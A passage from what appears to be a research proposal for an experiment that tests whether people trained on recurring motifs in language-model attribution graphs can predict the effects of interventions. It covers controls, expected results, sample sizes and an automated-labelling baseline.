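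- Near misses, which contain something very like a motif that works differently. One might have the familiar path through a state, but with a direct path so strong that suppressing the state hardly changes the answer.

No model performs the computation shown in a scrambled graph, so researchers would have to find the correct answer by simulating how the change spreads through the graph. For a fair comparison, they would also have to score readers' answers on some real graphs in the same way.

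The pattern of results would help to distinguish three possible effects of training.

| What readers learned | Graphs with their motifs | Graphs with other motifs | Scrambled graphs | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The motifs and when they apply | Clear gain | Little gain | Little gain | No loss, perhaps a gain |
| How to read graphs in general | Gain | Similar gain | Some gain | Some gain |
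| The motifs, but not their limits | Clear gain | Little gain | Little gain | Loss |

The near misses are essential because without them, readers who had learned to apply a motif everywhere could look like experts. Researchers should also record how confident readers are, since a confident mistake is more likely to go unchecked.

The experiment could be fairly small if it compared each trained person's scores on the two sets of motifs. About 34 trained readers would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a standard deviation. Comparing a trained group with the untrained group would take about 64 people in each to detect a difference of the same relative size.

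Researchers could also mark in advance which nodes belong to each set of motifs, and check whether the gain from training rises with coverage. Graphs with 30% coverage should show only a small gain, since by the formula the number of items falls by less than a third.

The main obstacle is finding enough motifs to teach. Interventions must have confirmed each motif's function, and the motif must appear in graphs on several subjects. The path from a city to a capital and the default of declining to answer are reasonable candidates, but these two would cover little of most graphs. A pilot with them could still show whether people can learn a motif on one subject and use it on another.

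The full experiment should also include participants who get no training but see graphs in which a program has already grouped the nodes and labelled each group. If they predicted the effects of interventions as well as the trained readers did, researchers would do better to improve the software than to spend weeks learning motifs.
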